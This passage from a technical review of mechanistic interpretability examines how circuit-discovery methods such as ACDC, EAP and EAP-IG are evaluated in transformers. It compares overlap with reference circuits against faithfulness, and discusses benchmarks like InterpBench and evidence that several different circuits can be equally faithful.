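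Node overlap and edge overlap can be very different. Suppose a model has four heads in successive layers, H1 to H4, and each head reads only what the previous head wrote. The reference circuit is the chain from the input through H1, H2, H3 and H4 to the logits, which has five edges. A search returns the same four heads but connects them as two separate chains, one from the input through H1 and H3 to the logits and the other through H2 and H4. Only two of these six edges (input to H1 and H4 to the logits) are in the reference.

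| Measure | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Recall | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| IoU | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/9 = 0.22 |

The discovered circuit also has a faithfulness of 0 because it leaves out the edge from H1 to H2. H2 therefore receives H1's corrupted output and passes corrupted information on to H3 and H4. Comparing only the nodes would not reveal this error, because the discovered circuit has the same nodes as the reference circuit.

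### ACDC's evaluation with ROC curves

A discovery method returns a different circuit at each threshold, so Conmy and colleagues treat the search as a classification problem, in which each edge of the model is classified as inside or outside the reference circuit. At each threshold they compute the true positive rate (recall) and the false positive rate, the share of non-reference edges that the discovered circuit includes. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUC) is 1 if the method ranks every reference edge above all the others and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. Between two thresholds they assume the worst case, so the curve rises in steps.

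They took their reference circuits from earlier manual work and compared ACDC with two other methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns a mask over the model's components, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components with a gradient estimate. These are the edge-level areas when all three methods minimize KL divergence.

| Method and ablation | Docstring | Greater-Than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
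| ACDC, corrupted activations | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| SP, corrupted activations | 0.937 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| HISP, corrupted activations | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.789 |
| ACDC, zeros | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 |
| SP, zeros | 0.428 | 0.163 | 0.486 |
| HISP, zeros | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.792 |

ACDC has the largest area on all three tasks with corrupted activations, but on IOI it drops almost to chance with zero ablation. (HISP's two rows are nearly identical, which is odd for two different ablations and may be an error.)

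A large area under the ROC curve doesn't guarantee a precise circuit, because the reference contains few of the model's edges. The IOI reference has 1,041 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges. Suppose a circuit includes 90% of the reference edges and only 5% of the others. It has about 937 correct edges and 1,570 incorrect ones, so its precision is 37%. If this were the only threshold tested, the area would still be 0.86.

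Results at a single threshold can mislead in the other direction. Conmy and colleagues report in the ACDC abstract that the algorithm selected 68 edges for Greater-Than, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The reference has 262 edges, so precision is perfect but recall and IoU are both 0.26. They used the task's probability difference instead of KL divergence for this run. With that metric, ACDC's area over all thresholds on Greater-Than is 0.461, no better than a random ranking.

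### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues tested whether circuits that overlap well with a reference are also faithful. Earlier work had found that EAP recovers the nodes of manual circuits with high precision and recall. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients variant, did at least as well overall on IOI and Greater-Than. EAP multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the loss on the clean prompt, so it misses an edge whose gradient is zero there. EAP-IG can detect such an edge because it averages the gradient over five steps.

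They also measured each edge's effect exactly with activation patching. The table gives the average metric for the full model and for the corrupted prompts (the empty circuit). The last column, calculated from these two values, is the normalized faithfulness of a circuit that favours neither the right nor the wrong answers.

| Task | Example | Metric | Full model | Corrupted | Score with no preference |
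|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | logit difference | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Gender-Bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | logit difference | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or higher) | probability difference | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| Capital–Country | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | logit difference | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
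| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | probability difference | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | probability difference | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 |

For each method, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none of the smaller ones was faithful. They selected edges greedily by absolute score, starting from the logits, then pruned dead nodes and evaluated each circuit with counterfactual patching.

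EAP failed most clearly on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. It had selected many heads without selecting any edges into them, so pruning removed those heads. Pruning left nothing of the 100- and 200-edge circuits and cut the 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. The other methods avoided this problem because they gave a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to MLP 0, the first MLP layer, which a faithful circuit needs.

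On Hypernymy, EAP's circuit was halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges. EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful at that size, but circuits based on the exact patching effects were not. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have reached full faithfulness by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. EAP-IG also beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every circuit size on Capital–Country, and by about 0.1 on Greater-Than at the small sizes that matter most.

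On IOI, however, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while activation patching with the logit difference quickly passed 0.8. Both gradient methods passed 0.8 on Gender-Bias, but this is weak evidence that their circuits are faithful, because a circuit with no preference between "she" and "he" already scores 0.79 there. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG's circuits were again more faithful than EAP's wherever the two differed noticeably.

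### High overlap without faithfulness

To compare overlap with faithfulness, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, which on IOI means essentially no preference for the right name. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful, which corresponds to a probability difference of about 0.19, compared with 0.81 for the full model.

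The same problem occurs at the level of edges in subject-verb agreement, with the activation patching circuit as the reference. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overtook EAP-IG's in both node and edge overlap with the reference, but EAP's circuit was quite unfaithful at that size, while the EAP-IG and activation patching circuits were quite faithful.

Researchers also use overlap to judge whether a model solves two tasks with the same mechanism. Hanna and colleagues tested this by running each task's circuit on every other task. They expected most circuits to fail on other tasks, so they added three related tasks: Greater-Than with prices, Greater-Than with number sequences, and Country–Capital, which reverses Capital–Country. For each of the original six tasks, they used the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful on that task. For the new tasks, they used EAP-IG circuits of 200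 or 300 edges. They divided each cross-task score by the score of the tested task's own circuit.

Every pair of circuits had a node IoU of at least about 0.25, which is not much more than chance. Two sets of 50 nodes drawn at random from the model's 156 heads and MLP layers have an IoU of about 0.19. Edge IoU was often between 0.05 and 0.15, and about 0.4 for closely related tasks. Hanna and colleagues tested each overlap against random selection using the hypergeometric distribution, and most were significant (p < 0.01). But most pairs of circuits had near-zero faithfulness on each other's tasks, so a significant overlap doesn't mean that two tasks share a mechanism.

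Across all pairs, the correlation with faithfulness was 0.86 for node IoU and 0.83 for edge IoU. A linear regression on node IoU explained 74% of the variance in faithfulness, and adding edge IoU didn't improve it. But overlap predicted little for pairs with intermediate overlap. These are the useful cases, since circuits that share almost nothing are bound to fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits are bound to succeed. The two new Greater-Than variants had a node IoU of 0.64 and high faithfulness in both directions. Hypernymy and Capital–Country had a similar node IoU, 0.58, but the Hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on Capital–Country while the Capital–Country circuit scored only 0.20 on Hypernymy.

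Part of the difference between 0.61 and 0.20 comes from the scale. A circuit with no preference scores 0.52 on Capital–Country and 0.25 on Hypernymy. If the Capital–Country circuit scores between 0.85 and 1 on its own task, a cross-task score of 0.61 corresponds to a logit difference between about −0.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.12 for the full model. So the Hypernymy circuit does little more than remove the preference for the wrong country. The 0.20 likewise corresponds to a slight preference for the wrong categories. This pair is therefore weaker evidence of a one-way relationship than it appears from the two scores, although it still shows that an IoU near 0.6 can occur without a shared mechanism. The 0% result on IOI is better evidence against overlap because it doesn't depend on the scale.

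### Why the two measures come apart

Overlap counts every edge equally, even though the model depends on some edges more than others. A circuit that contains 999 of the 1,000 edges in a reference has a recall of 0.999, even if the missing edge is the one from the input to MLP 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is close to 0. Hanna and colleagues suggest a measure that weights edges by importance, such as a weighted graph edit distance (the total cost of turning one graph into the other). Researchers would then have to publish a score for every edge, and an importance estimate that misses backup components would give those components too little weight.

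IoU is symmetric, but cross-task faithfulness depends on which task's circuit is run on the other task. If a circuit of 30 nodes lies entirely inside one of 50, their IoU is 0.60 in either order, even though the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one's nodes and the smaller contains only 60% of the larger one's. Hanna and colleagues therefore also tried recall, which is not symmetric. Recall reflected the large Hypernymy circuit's coverage of many of the others, but it overestimated the similarity of several pairs, including Greater-Than and Hypernymy.

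The reference may also be wrong. Conmy and colleagues warn that manual circuits probably include unneeded edges and miss more important ones. Turning a published description into a list of edges also takes judgement. For IOI, they connected every head in one class to every head in the next and added all the connections between those heads and the MLP layers. This gave 1,041 edges, compared with Geng and colleagues' 963. For Greater-Than, connections from early layers would have made up more than half of the circuit if they had followed the full published description, so of these they kept only the ones from MLP layers.

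ACDC had its best overlap score on the docstring task, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.982, but the reference circuit does not do the task. Conmy and colleagues scored the reference circuit and several others using corrupted activations.

| Docstring circuit | Edges | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Reference | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
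| ACDC, KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC, logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, low threshold | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| The eight manually found heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |

The reference circuit ranks the wrong argument names above the correct one, and so does the 34-edge ACDC circuit, which closely resembles it. The two larger ACDC circuits match the model's output much more closely. However, most of their edges count as errors when compared with the reference, since even a 98-edge circuit containing all 37 reference edges would have a precision of only 38%.

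This doesn't show that Heimersheim and Janiak misunderstood the docstring model. They had no software for testing individual edges, so they never scored the 37-edge version, which Conmy and colleagues reconstructed from their description. The reconstruction also merges token positions, which Heimersheim and Janiak treated separately. The ablations differed too, since Heimersheim and Janiak patched clean head outputs into a corrupted run, while Conmy and colleagues searched for edges by patching corrupted activations into a clean run. A method can therefore disagree with the reference without being wrong, because it tests something slightly different.

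Overlap has the advantage of giving credit for finding the negative name movers, which scores that reward performance do not. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* attributes its good overlap scores partly to finding the negative and backup name movers, which other algorithms tend to miss. However, this advantage depends on having a trustworthy reference. Two faithful circuits can also differ in most of their edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reached the same conclusion with two discovery methods that chose largely different edges.

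### Compiled models and their reference circuits

A reference circuit is much more trustworthy when researchers built the model to contain it. Overlap is then the right measure, because it detects errors that faithfulness can't. For example, the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself but has low precision against a small known circuit.

A Tracr model's algorithm is known, but the correct set of edges still depends on the ablation. With corrupted activations, ACDC's edge-level area under the ROC curve was 0.679 on the model that computes the proportion of x tokens and 0.200 on the list-reversal model. With zero ablation, it was 1.000 on both.

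Miller and colleagues traced this result to the reference circuits that Conmy and colleagues used. Those circuits contain the edges needed under zero ablation, including edges that carry only token positions, which a search with corrupted activations rightly drops. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resample ablation, ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered both circuits perfectly.

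They also changed SP and HISP to score edges directly. Conmy and colleagues had run both methods on nodes and then included every edge between selected nodes, so the methods couldn't leave out an unimportant edge between two important nodes.

### Training a transformer to contain a circuit

Tracr models are easy test cases because most of their weights and activations are zero, and they don't store several features in overlapping directions, which trained models are thought to do. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits with more realistic weights. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

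Before training, they assign each component of the known circuit to a component of the new transformer and leave some attention heads unassigned. Training then combines three objectives.

1. Run both models on one input, but replace one component's activation with its value on a second input. The new transformer should give the same output as the known circuit does under the matching replacement.
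2. Make the same kind of replacement in a component that has no role in the circuit. The output should still be the right answer for the first input.
3. Without any replacement, the transformer should give the right answer.

Training continued until the 16 main models satisfied the first two conditions on all validation examples. Without the second objective, which this method introduced, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output, so the reference would have been incomplete.

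These reference circuits also have limits, because components outside the circuit can still contribute a constant value that later components rely on, and some of them matter under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on the 16 main models by edge-level AUC. ACDC clearly beat SP on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), with a 74% chance that a randomly chosen ACDC result is better than a randomly chosen SP result. The two methods had performed about equally well on the manual circuits that Conmy and colleagues used as references. ACDC also beat EAP and an edge-level version of SP. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients are equally good because the difference between them wasn't statistically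 significant, but with only 16 models, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

EAP did poorly, possibly because of how these models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, perhaps because training continued until the models satisfied the conditions perfectly. Small gradients would hurt a method that relies on gradients at a single point, but a language model trained on ordinary text may not have them.

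### Do results carry over to trained models?

Gupta and colleagues admit that their models are very small and each does a single task, so results on them may not predict results on larger models. They still regard the benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it won't find faithful circuits in state-of-the-art language models.

We can check that claim against the results in MIB. Mueller and colleagues trained one InterpBench-style model to contain a known IOI circuit and measured each method's edge-level AUC on it. The table compares these AUCs with the methods' CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. A CMD of 0 is best.

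| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

A method can find the known circuit well but do poorly on the trained model. Information flow routes and EAP-IG-inputs have the same area, but their CMD differs by a factor of 14. EAP finds the known circuit slightly better with mean ablation than with counterfactual ablation, but the circuits it finds in GPT-2 small with mean ablation match the model much less well. This is probably partly because the CMD test uses counterfactual ablation.

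Exact edge patching is a counterexample to the worst-case argument, since it did worse than random on the known circuit but had the best CMD on GPT-2 small. CMD mostly reflects large circuits, so it alone doesn't show that the method finds useful small ones. But Hanna and colleagues found that small circuits from activation patching in GPT-2 small quickly exceeded 0.8 on IOI, so failing on a constructed model doesn't rule out success on a trained one. Exact patching's low area could come from its smaller number of prompts, or from something specific to the constructed model. The random ranking scored 0.44 rather than the expected 0.50, which also suggests that results from this single model are noisy, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

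## Why different circuits can be equally faithful

Scoring a circuit by its overlap with a reference assumes that the model has only one right circuit for the behaviour. If it has several, a method that finds one of them loses points for missing the edges of another. Hanna and colleagues' circuit was unfaithful despite its high overlap, and researchers have also found accurate circuits that share hardly any edges.

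### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call a circuit $\varepsilon$-faithful if its accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ below the full model's:

$$\text{Acc}(C) \ge \text{Acc}(M) - \varepsilon.$$

A task has non-unique circuits if two different circuits meet this condition. The non-uniqueness is strong if their edge IoU is also below some small $\tau$, whose value is not specified. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the right answer above one wrong answer, with every edge outside the circuit set to zero.

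Their search extends DiscoGP, Yu and colleagues' mask-training method. Once the search has found a circuit $R$, the next run adds a penalty for using the same edges:

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R} p_e,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model and $p_e$ is the probability that the new run keeps edge $e$.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both answer every prompt correctly, but they share only 96 edges. The table compares the overlap of such pairs with the overlap between circuits from two ordinary DiscoGP runs with different random starting points.

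| Task | Accuracy of the penalized pair | IoU with the penalty | IoU without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| "Margaret is describing" (herself) | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| "Ruth wasn't discussing" (herself, not themselves) | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| "This woman sees these" (eyes) | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

Chen, Jin and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. For IOI, two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, an IoU of 1.9%, and the real pair shares twice as many. The pair's edge IoU of 4.1% is also low, even for penalized runs. In a separate series of 20 such runs on IOI, the first two circuits had an IoU of 12.9%. The pair's node IoU is 64%, but random sets would reach 54% because each circuit contains about 70% of the model's nodes.

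Of the 7,382 edges that appear in at least one of the 20 circuits in the series, only 11 appear in all of them. Each circuit contains about 3% of the model's edges, and 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 shared edges also do the task with over 90% accuracy when everything else is set to zero. A small core therefore persists, at least on IOI, although Chen, Jin and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence that the circuits have no common core.

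The search gave similar results on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, although its circuits were less accurate (80% on average for IOI).

### How much accuracy allows

Accuracy is a loose condition because circuits with very different normalized faithfulness can all reach 100% accuracy. It also has no upper limit, so a circuit that outperforms the model passes.

A stricter objective gives more similar circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI from several random starting points. When they optimized only for predicting the correct name, the lowest IoU between any two circuits was 0.06. When they optimized for matching the model's whole output distribution, measured by KL divergence, the lowest was 0.34. They think the KL objective keeps edges that serve the model's output in general and have little to do with the task. Even if they are right, those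 edges belong in a circuit that is claimed to reproduce the model's output, and under that claim much of the apparent freedom in choosing a circuit disappears.

Circuits still vary somewhat under KL divergence, which ACDC uses. Changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer gave different IOI circuits, with about 350 edges each. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in every run.

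Chen, Jin and colleagues' claim that the penalized IOI circuits are separate routes through the intact model is also doubtful. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit leaves 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges in place. If the other circuit were an independent route, the model should still do the task with almost all of it intact, but accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or zeroing more than a thousand edges damages the model in other ways. Each circuit was run with everything else set to zero, which is far from normal operation, so its accuracy can't show that the model uses it on ordinary prompts.

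The smallest circuit they found gives a clearer reason for caution. They searched the 11 common edges for the smallest subset that still does the task and found a single path of three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the logits. This path alone gives the right answer on 86.7% of IOI prompts.

That head is one of Wang and colleagues' two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer in the intact model. It probably succeeds here because nothing feeds its query or key, so it attends equally to every token. It then lowers each name's logit once for every time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. If this is right, the circuit gets the answer by counting names, using a head that has the opposite effect in the full model.

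### Resampling the data and changing the settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, study variation that arises without any penalty. They treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts that would differ with another sample. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of every edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For the EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

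They then reran discovery with EAP-IG on changed data for three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For the bootstrap, they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Change to the data | Mean IoU between circuits | Mean circuit error |
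|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New dataset from the same source | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts (not for subject-verb agreement) | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap is meant to approximate the variation between new datasets of the same size, so it is odd that it gave the least stable circuits. Until someone explains why it did, the 0.56 may overstate how much an ordinary change of sample affects the circuit.

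The bootstrap circuits disagree with the model on 44% of prompts, so they are not equally faithful alternatives. Part of the variation must come from discovery runs that failed to find a good circuit. The error varied much less than the structure. Its standard deviation was about 12% of its mean, compared with 34% for the IoU. A researcher who repeats the discovery and gets a similar score therefore can't conclude that the circuit is similar.

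Changing the analysis settings had an even larger effect. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven combinations of estimator, averaging method and ablation gave circuits with 3 to 12 edges. One of them, with nine edges, shared only one edge with the six-edge median circuit (an IoU of 0.07). None of the seven circuits agreed with the model on more than 31% of prompts, so this comparison shows that the settings matter but not that several good circuits exist. Two of the settings apparently returned the same six edges but had errors of 0.69 and 0.82, probably because they used different ablations.

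The study covers only EAP and its variants, and its IoU counts all edges equally. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard acknowledge that a core of important edges could stay stable while less important edges change.

### A core that most circuits share

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides evidence for such a core. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". The prompts consist of random words, either from one of four frequency bands (rare to common) or from a mixture of them. For each of these five conditions, the researchers ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

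In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, two circuits from the same condition had an average IoU of 0.39, and two from different conditions averaged 0.37. Nearly all the difference between circuits therefore came from rerunning the search on new prompts, and very little from word frequency. But a circuit kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy on the prompts from another run of the same condition.

The edges divide according to how many of the five conditions selected them:

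- Edges that all five conditions selected recover between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy by themselves, and the share is smallest in the largest model.
- Adding the edges that at least three conditions selected closes at least 99% of the remaining gap, in every model except the smallest.
- Edges that only one condition selected have an accuracy of 0% by themselves, and only 1% to 2% of them reappear in all three runs.

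Edges in the third group are still useful. Adding one condition's own edges to the universal ones raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.76, depending on the model, while adding equally many random edges raised it by at most 0.03. On the other conditions, the condition's own edges gave 81% to 97% of their original gain. They evidently help with copying in general, and the search could have chosen others with the same effect.

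The level of evaluation determines whether a researcher would notice any of this. The universal edges have an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62 in an edge-level test, but between 0.51 and 0.99 in a coarser test that keeps all the outgoing edges of their components. In the coarser test, the universal core of the largest model seems almost sufficient, because the test restores the edges on which the circuits differ. Circuits can therefore have low edge overlap but nearly identical components.

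To check that their pipeline didn't find circuits interchangeable simply because it couldn't detect differences, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorized one. Circuits for the same mechanism had an IoU of 0.79 and worked on each other's data. Circuits for different mechanisms had an IoU of 0.21, and the parts specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other. Testing whether circuits work on each other's data is more reliable than measuring IoU, since circuits in Pythia-1.4B behaved the same despite an IoU of 0.39.

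This result is more consistent with the 11 common edges on IOI than the title *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests. Both studies find that the strict intersection of many circuits is small. Chen, Jin and colleagues didn't test the edges that most of their circuits share, and they designed their penalty to make such edges rare. The copying study's replication on subject-verb agreement also found a majority core that recovers nearly all of the circuit's accuracy, but both tasks are simple and the largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters.

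### Whether a unique explanation exists

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. They count two explanations as incompatible if the two have the same goal and the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

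To test this, they trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, such as one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR. They found many circuits with zero error. They also found several valid interpretations of a single circuit, since more than one assignment of its activations to 0 and 1 is consistent with a sequence of logic gates.

They also worked in the other direction, proposing an algorithm and then searching for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when their values are swapped between inputs. XOR, for example, can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". A network can pass this test for more than one algorithm, and for one algorithm in several places. The demonstration is exhaustive, but it covers only tiny networks with few possible inputs, so there are fewer observations to rule out candidates. A language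 model can be tested on far more prompts, but it also has vastly more subgraphs.

Chen, Jin and colleagues offer a proof that low-overlap circuits exist in large models. They treat a circuit's output as a sum of fixed contributions from its parts and round the sums to a grid. If there are more circuits than grid cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and give almost the same output. A further counting condition ensures that at least one such pair has a low IoU.

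The conditions are hard to meet. With the proof's count of 156 removable parts, GPT-2 small has at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. Even the coarsest grid has $2^D$ cells, where $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of outputs to match. With one logit difference per prompt, the argument covers at most about 150 prompts. If all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits must match, it doesn't cover even one. A shared cell shows only that the two circuits resemble each other. The theorem assumes that they resemble the full model, so the argument rests mostly on the experiments.

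Interventions can sometimes distinguish candidate circuits that can't be told apart by their outputs. In an informal experiment on a toy network, two subcircuits matched the full network equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. The researchers then changed single activations and compared the effects.

| Where they intervened | Normal activation values | Extreme activation values |
|---|---|---|
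| On nodes in the subcircuit | one candidate tracked the network slightly better | most candidates passed |
| On nodes outside it | almost no effect, so both passed | both failed |

Only one of the four tests distinguished the candidates, and the difference was small. The extreme values inside the subcircuit were uninformative, probably because the network's activation function levels off there. The failures in the last cell are hard to interpret, because a node can be irrelevant over its normal range and still disrupt the output when it is set far outside that range. Averaging the four tests favoured one subcircuit, but the researchers didn't consider the margin decisive.

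### Whether completeness and minimality narrow the field

The complement score hardly helps to choose among equally faithful circuits, because removing any of them can break the task, as with the bottleneck circuits discussed earlier. Chen, Jin and colleagues trained circuits to do well on this score, and removing any one of their 20 penalized IOI circuits left the model with an accuracy between 44.7% and 47.9%, close to guessing between two names.

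The three-edge path fails the more demanding knockout test. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed only the edge from head 7 in layer 10 to the logits, the full model's accuracy stayed at 99.8%. Removing the same edge from the three-edge circuit cuts its only route to the output. Wang and colleagues' criterion rules out such a large difference between how the circuit and the model respond to the same knockout. The paper doesn't report knockouts for the larger circuits. One such test would remove from the model the 1,062 edges that are in the first IOI circuit but not in the second. Accuracy should collapse if the first circuit describes what the model does, and barely change if the second does.

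Several circuits may fully agree with the model under knockouts. For example, adding a component that never affects the output to a complete circuit gives another complete circuit. Minimality would remove that component, but it doesn't always leave only one circuit. In the XOR network from the discussion of minimality, five circuits are subset-minimal: $v_1$ alone, and the four that pair one of $v_2$ and $v_3$ with one of $v_4$ and $v_5$. The smallest is $v_1$ alone. In the OR model, the two routes can be equally small, so even the smallest circuit isn't always unique.

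Choosing circuits by minimality can also give the wrong one when the faithfulness condition is loose. With a threshold of 85% accuracy on IOI, the three-edge path would rank above every circuit with hundreds of edges. Comparing circuits by size makes sense only when they already match the model under interventions.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that no edge of the path is indispensable, but their evidence is mixed. When they prohibited all three edges, their search found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found accurate circuits without the edges after splitting the prompts by name order. But the split replaces IOI with two easier tasks, because with only one order a circuit can always choose the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name repeats.

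### One circuit or a family

Chen, Jin and colleagues treat each discovered circuit as one valid realization among many for the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic version of this position, in which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it. Accepting many circuits works for claims of sufficiency, since two different sets of edges can both be enough for a task, but not for claims about what the model uses. If two circuits predict different results for the same knockout, at least one is wrong, and running the model once with that knockout shows which.

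Others would add criteria to reduce the number of candidates. The knockout results support this, because some circuits with high accuracy fail immediately. But the added criteria may still leave more than one circuit, and stricter criteria may reject every circuit small enough to understand. Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework that uses several complementary kinds of evidence instead of a single decisive criterion.

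The third option is to report a family of circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest a distribution over circuits, with the bootstrap results as a first approximation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the edges that most runs select. This helps readers judge how much to trust each edge. However, majority voting can fail when routes are interchangeable. If a model has three equivalent routes and each run keeps one at random, every route appears in about a third of the runs, and the majority circuit contains none of them. The copying task shows no sign of this, since its majority core works, but a researcher has to score the combined circuit to check.

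The search that produces a family of circuits also limits how varied the family can be. On the copying task, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size had an IoU between 0.28 and 0.60, so repeated runs of either method alone would have missed much of the variation. Repeated runs also take a lot of compute. The 75 ACDC circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, on models far smaller than those in current use.
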